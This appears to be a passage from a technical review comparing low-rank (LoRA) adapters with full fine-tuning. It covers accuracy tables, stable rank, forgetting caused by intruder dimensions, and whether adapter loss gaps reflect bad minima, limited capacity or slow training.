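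The accuracy gains on Llama-2-7B are less convincing than the change in rank. The table below shows average accuracy over the eight tasks. The last column leaves out WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Adapter rank | LoRA | PoLAR | Gain | Gain without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.51 | 73.26 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 72.59 | 73.51 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
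| 16 | 72.76 | 74.00 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 72.18 | 73.71 | 1.53 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from one task, where PoLAR gained between 5.8 and 9.4 points. LoRA did best at the lowest of the three learning rates Lion and colleagues tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. On the two ARC science-question tasks, PoLAR didn't raise the stable rank much and had no advantage over LoRA. Lion and colleagues read this as support for a link between stable rank and accuracy. The result is consistent with such a link, but PoLAR changes the optimiser and the parametrisation as well as the rank. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, PoLAR improved school-mathematics accuracy only from 85.37% to 85.67%.

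LoRA's very low stable rank therefore probably comes from how the two factors train together rather than from the task, and the scaling and learning rates can change it a great deal. How much it reduces accuracy is much less clear.

### Effects on what the model already knew

Low-rank training is often good at preserving a model's other abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and science knowledge that had nothing to do with the training data. After instruction training on code, the average score was 0.509 for a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 for full fine-tuning. Adapters also preserved these abilities better than weight decay or dropout did under full fine-tuning. (Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.)

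Part of that advantage could come from learning less, since the rank-64 adapter was also worse at code. Shuttleworth and colleagues addressed this by comparing models with nearly equal accuracy on the new task. Adapters still forgot less than full fine-tuning at the usual settings, but they forgot more at high learning rates. Across those runs, the number of intruder dimensions was strongly correlated with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but not significantly correlated with test accuracy.

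They then took a rank-8 adapter trained to detect duplicate questions and shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its size. Test accuracy stayed the same, and the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33%. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, and that their full size isn't needed for the new task.

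The harm builds up when one model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with every adapter than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. So a low-rank update can take a model further from its pretrained behaviour than a high-rank one. Low rank and small size are separate properties, though they are often conflated in the argument about bad minima.

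### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues compared adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. Instruction training used about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of questions and answers, and continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. The table gives the best scores on tests of programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

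| Training | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction training | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, instruction training | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.203 | 0.293 |

Rank mattered much more on code than on mathematics. After four epochs of code instruction training, adapters scored 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64. In mathematics, rank 64 was enough to reach 0.624. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. On a mixed dataset of chat and other language tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

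Thinking Machines' learning curves, which track log loss instead of test scores, fit this pattern. Adapters that had run out of capacity kept improving, but more slowly. Performance also depended on which layers were adapted. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Many experiments in the theoretical literature, including those by Kim and colleagues, adapt only attention matrices.

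For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines estimated that a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Having more parameters than bits to learn explains how well rank-one adapters did in those runs, but it also makes the runs easy cases for the theory, because a good low-rank update almost certainly exists.

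### What these comparisons can show about bad minima

An adapter that reaches the same loss as full fine-tuning is unlikely to be stuck at a bad minimum, unless full fine-tuning is stuck at an equally bad point. The high-rank runs by Thinking Machines are the best evidence of this kind because they compare losses directly and use the best learning rate for each method. However, the main runs lasted one epoch, and the loss was still falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so neither method had reached a minimum. The comparison therefore shows that nothing trapped the adapter during those runs, but not where it would have ended up with more training.

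A higher loss than full fine-tuning is harder to interpret, since several causes produce it.

| Possible cause | What should reduce the gap |
|---|---|
| Too few columns for the task | a higher adapter rank |
| Adapters on the wrong layers | adapting other matrices |
| Slow or unfinished training | more steps, a better learning rate or a better start |
| A bad minimum | a different start or an extra column, but not more steps |

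To test whether an adapter is stuck in a bad minimum or is too narrow, one could again truncate the full fine-tuning update to rank $r$. If the truncated update has a lower loss than the trained adapter, the adapter could have represented a better solution, but training failed to find it. Training the adapter for longer would then help show whether it was stuck or just improving slowly.

Thinking Machines found one gap between adapters and full fine-tuning that looks like a training problem. With 10,000 reasoning examples and large batches, adapters ended with a higher loss, and raising the rank didn't help. If bad minima like those in the earlier worked examples had caused the gap, a higher rank should have reduced it. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank over time. Thinking Machines attributes the gap to the way a product of matrices trains. Large batches also mean fewer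 steps for the same data, which would hurt most when $A$ still has to turn toward the right directions.

*ALLoRA* (Huang and Balestriero, 2024) gives other reasons why a short run may end early. Many LoRA set-ups apply dropout inside the adapter, which keeps $B$ near zero for longer and so delays the learning of $A$ too. Dropout also adds noise that averages out only over many steps. In the paper's tests, averaging the loss over hundreds of random dropout patterns still gave a poor estimate of the true average. *ALLoRA* removes dropout and the scaling factor, and gives larger learning rates to weights that are still small. If these changes close a gap, a bad minimum did not cause it.

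In Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining experiments, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to score 0.224, while full fine-tuning scored 0.218 with only 4 billion. Slow training, limited capacity or both could explain this. But the gap widened with more data and higher-rank adapters scored better, as one would expect if the adapters were too narrow.

Test accuracy alone can't show whether training avoided a spurious minimum. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' runs with $\alpha = 8$, a rank-64 adapter scored 86.7% on MNLI and full fine-tuning scored 86.2%. The adapter could have had a higher training loss and still done better on new examples, because restricting the rank can limit overfitting. A model at the global minimum of its training loss can also do badly on new data. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different weights, as the effective ranks of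 these models show.
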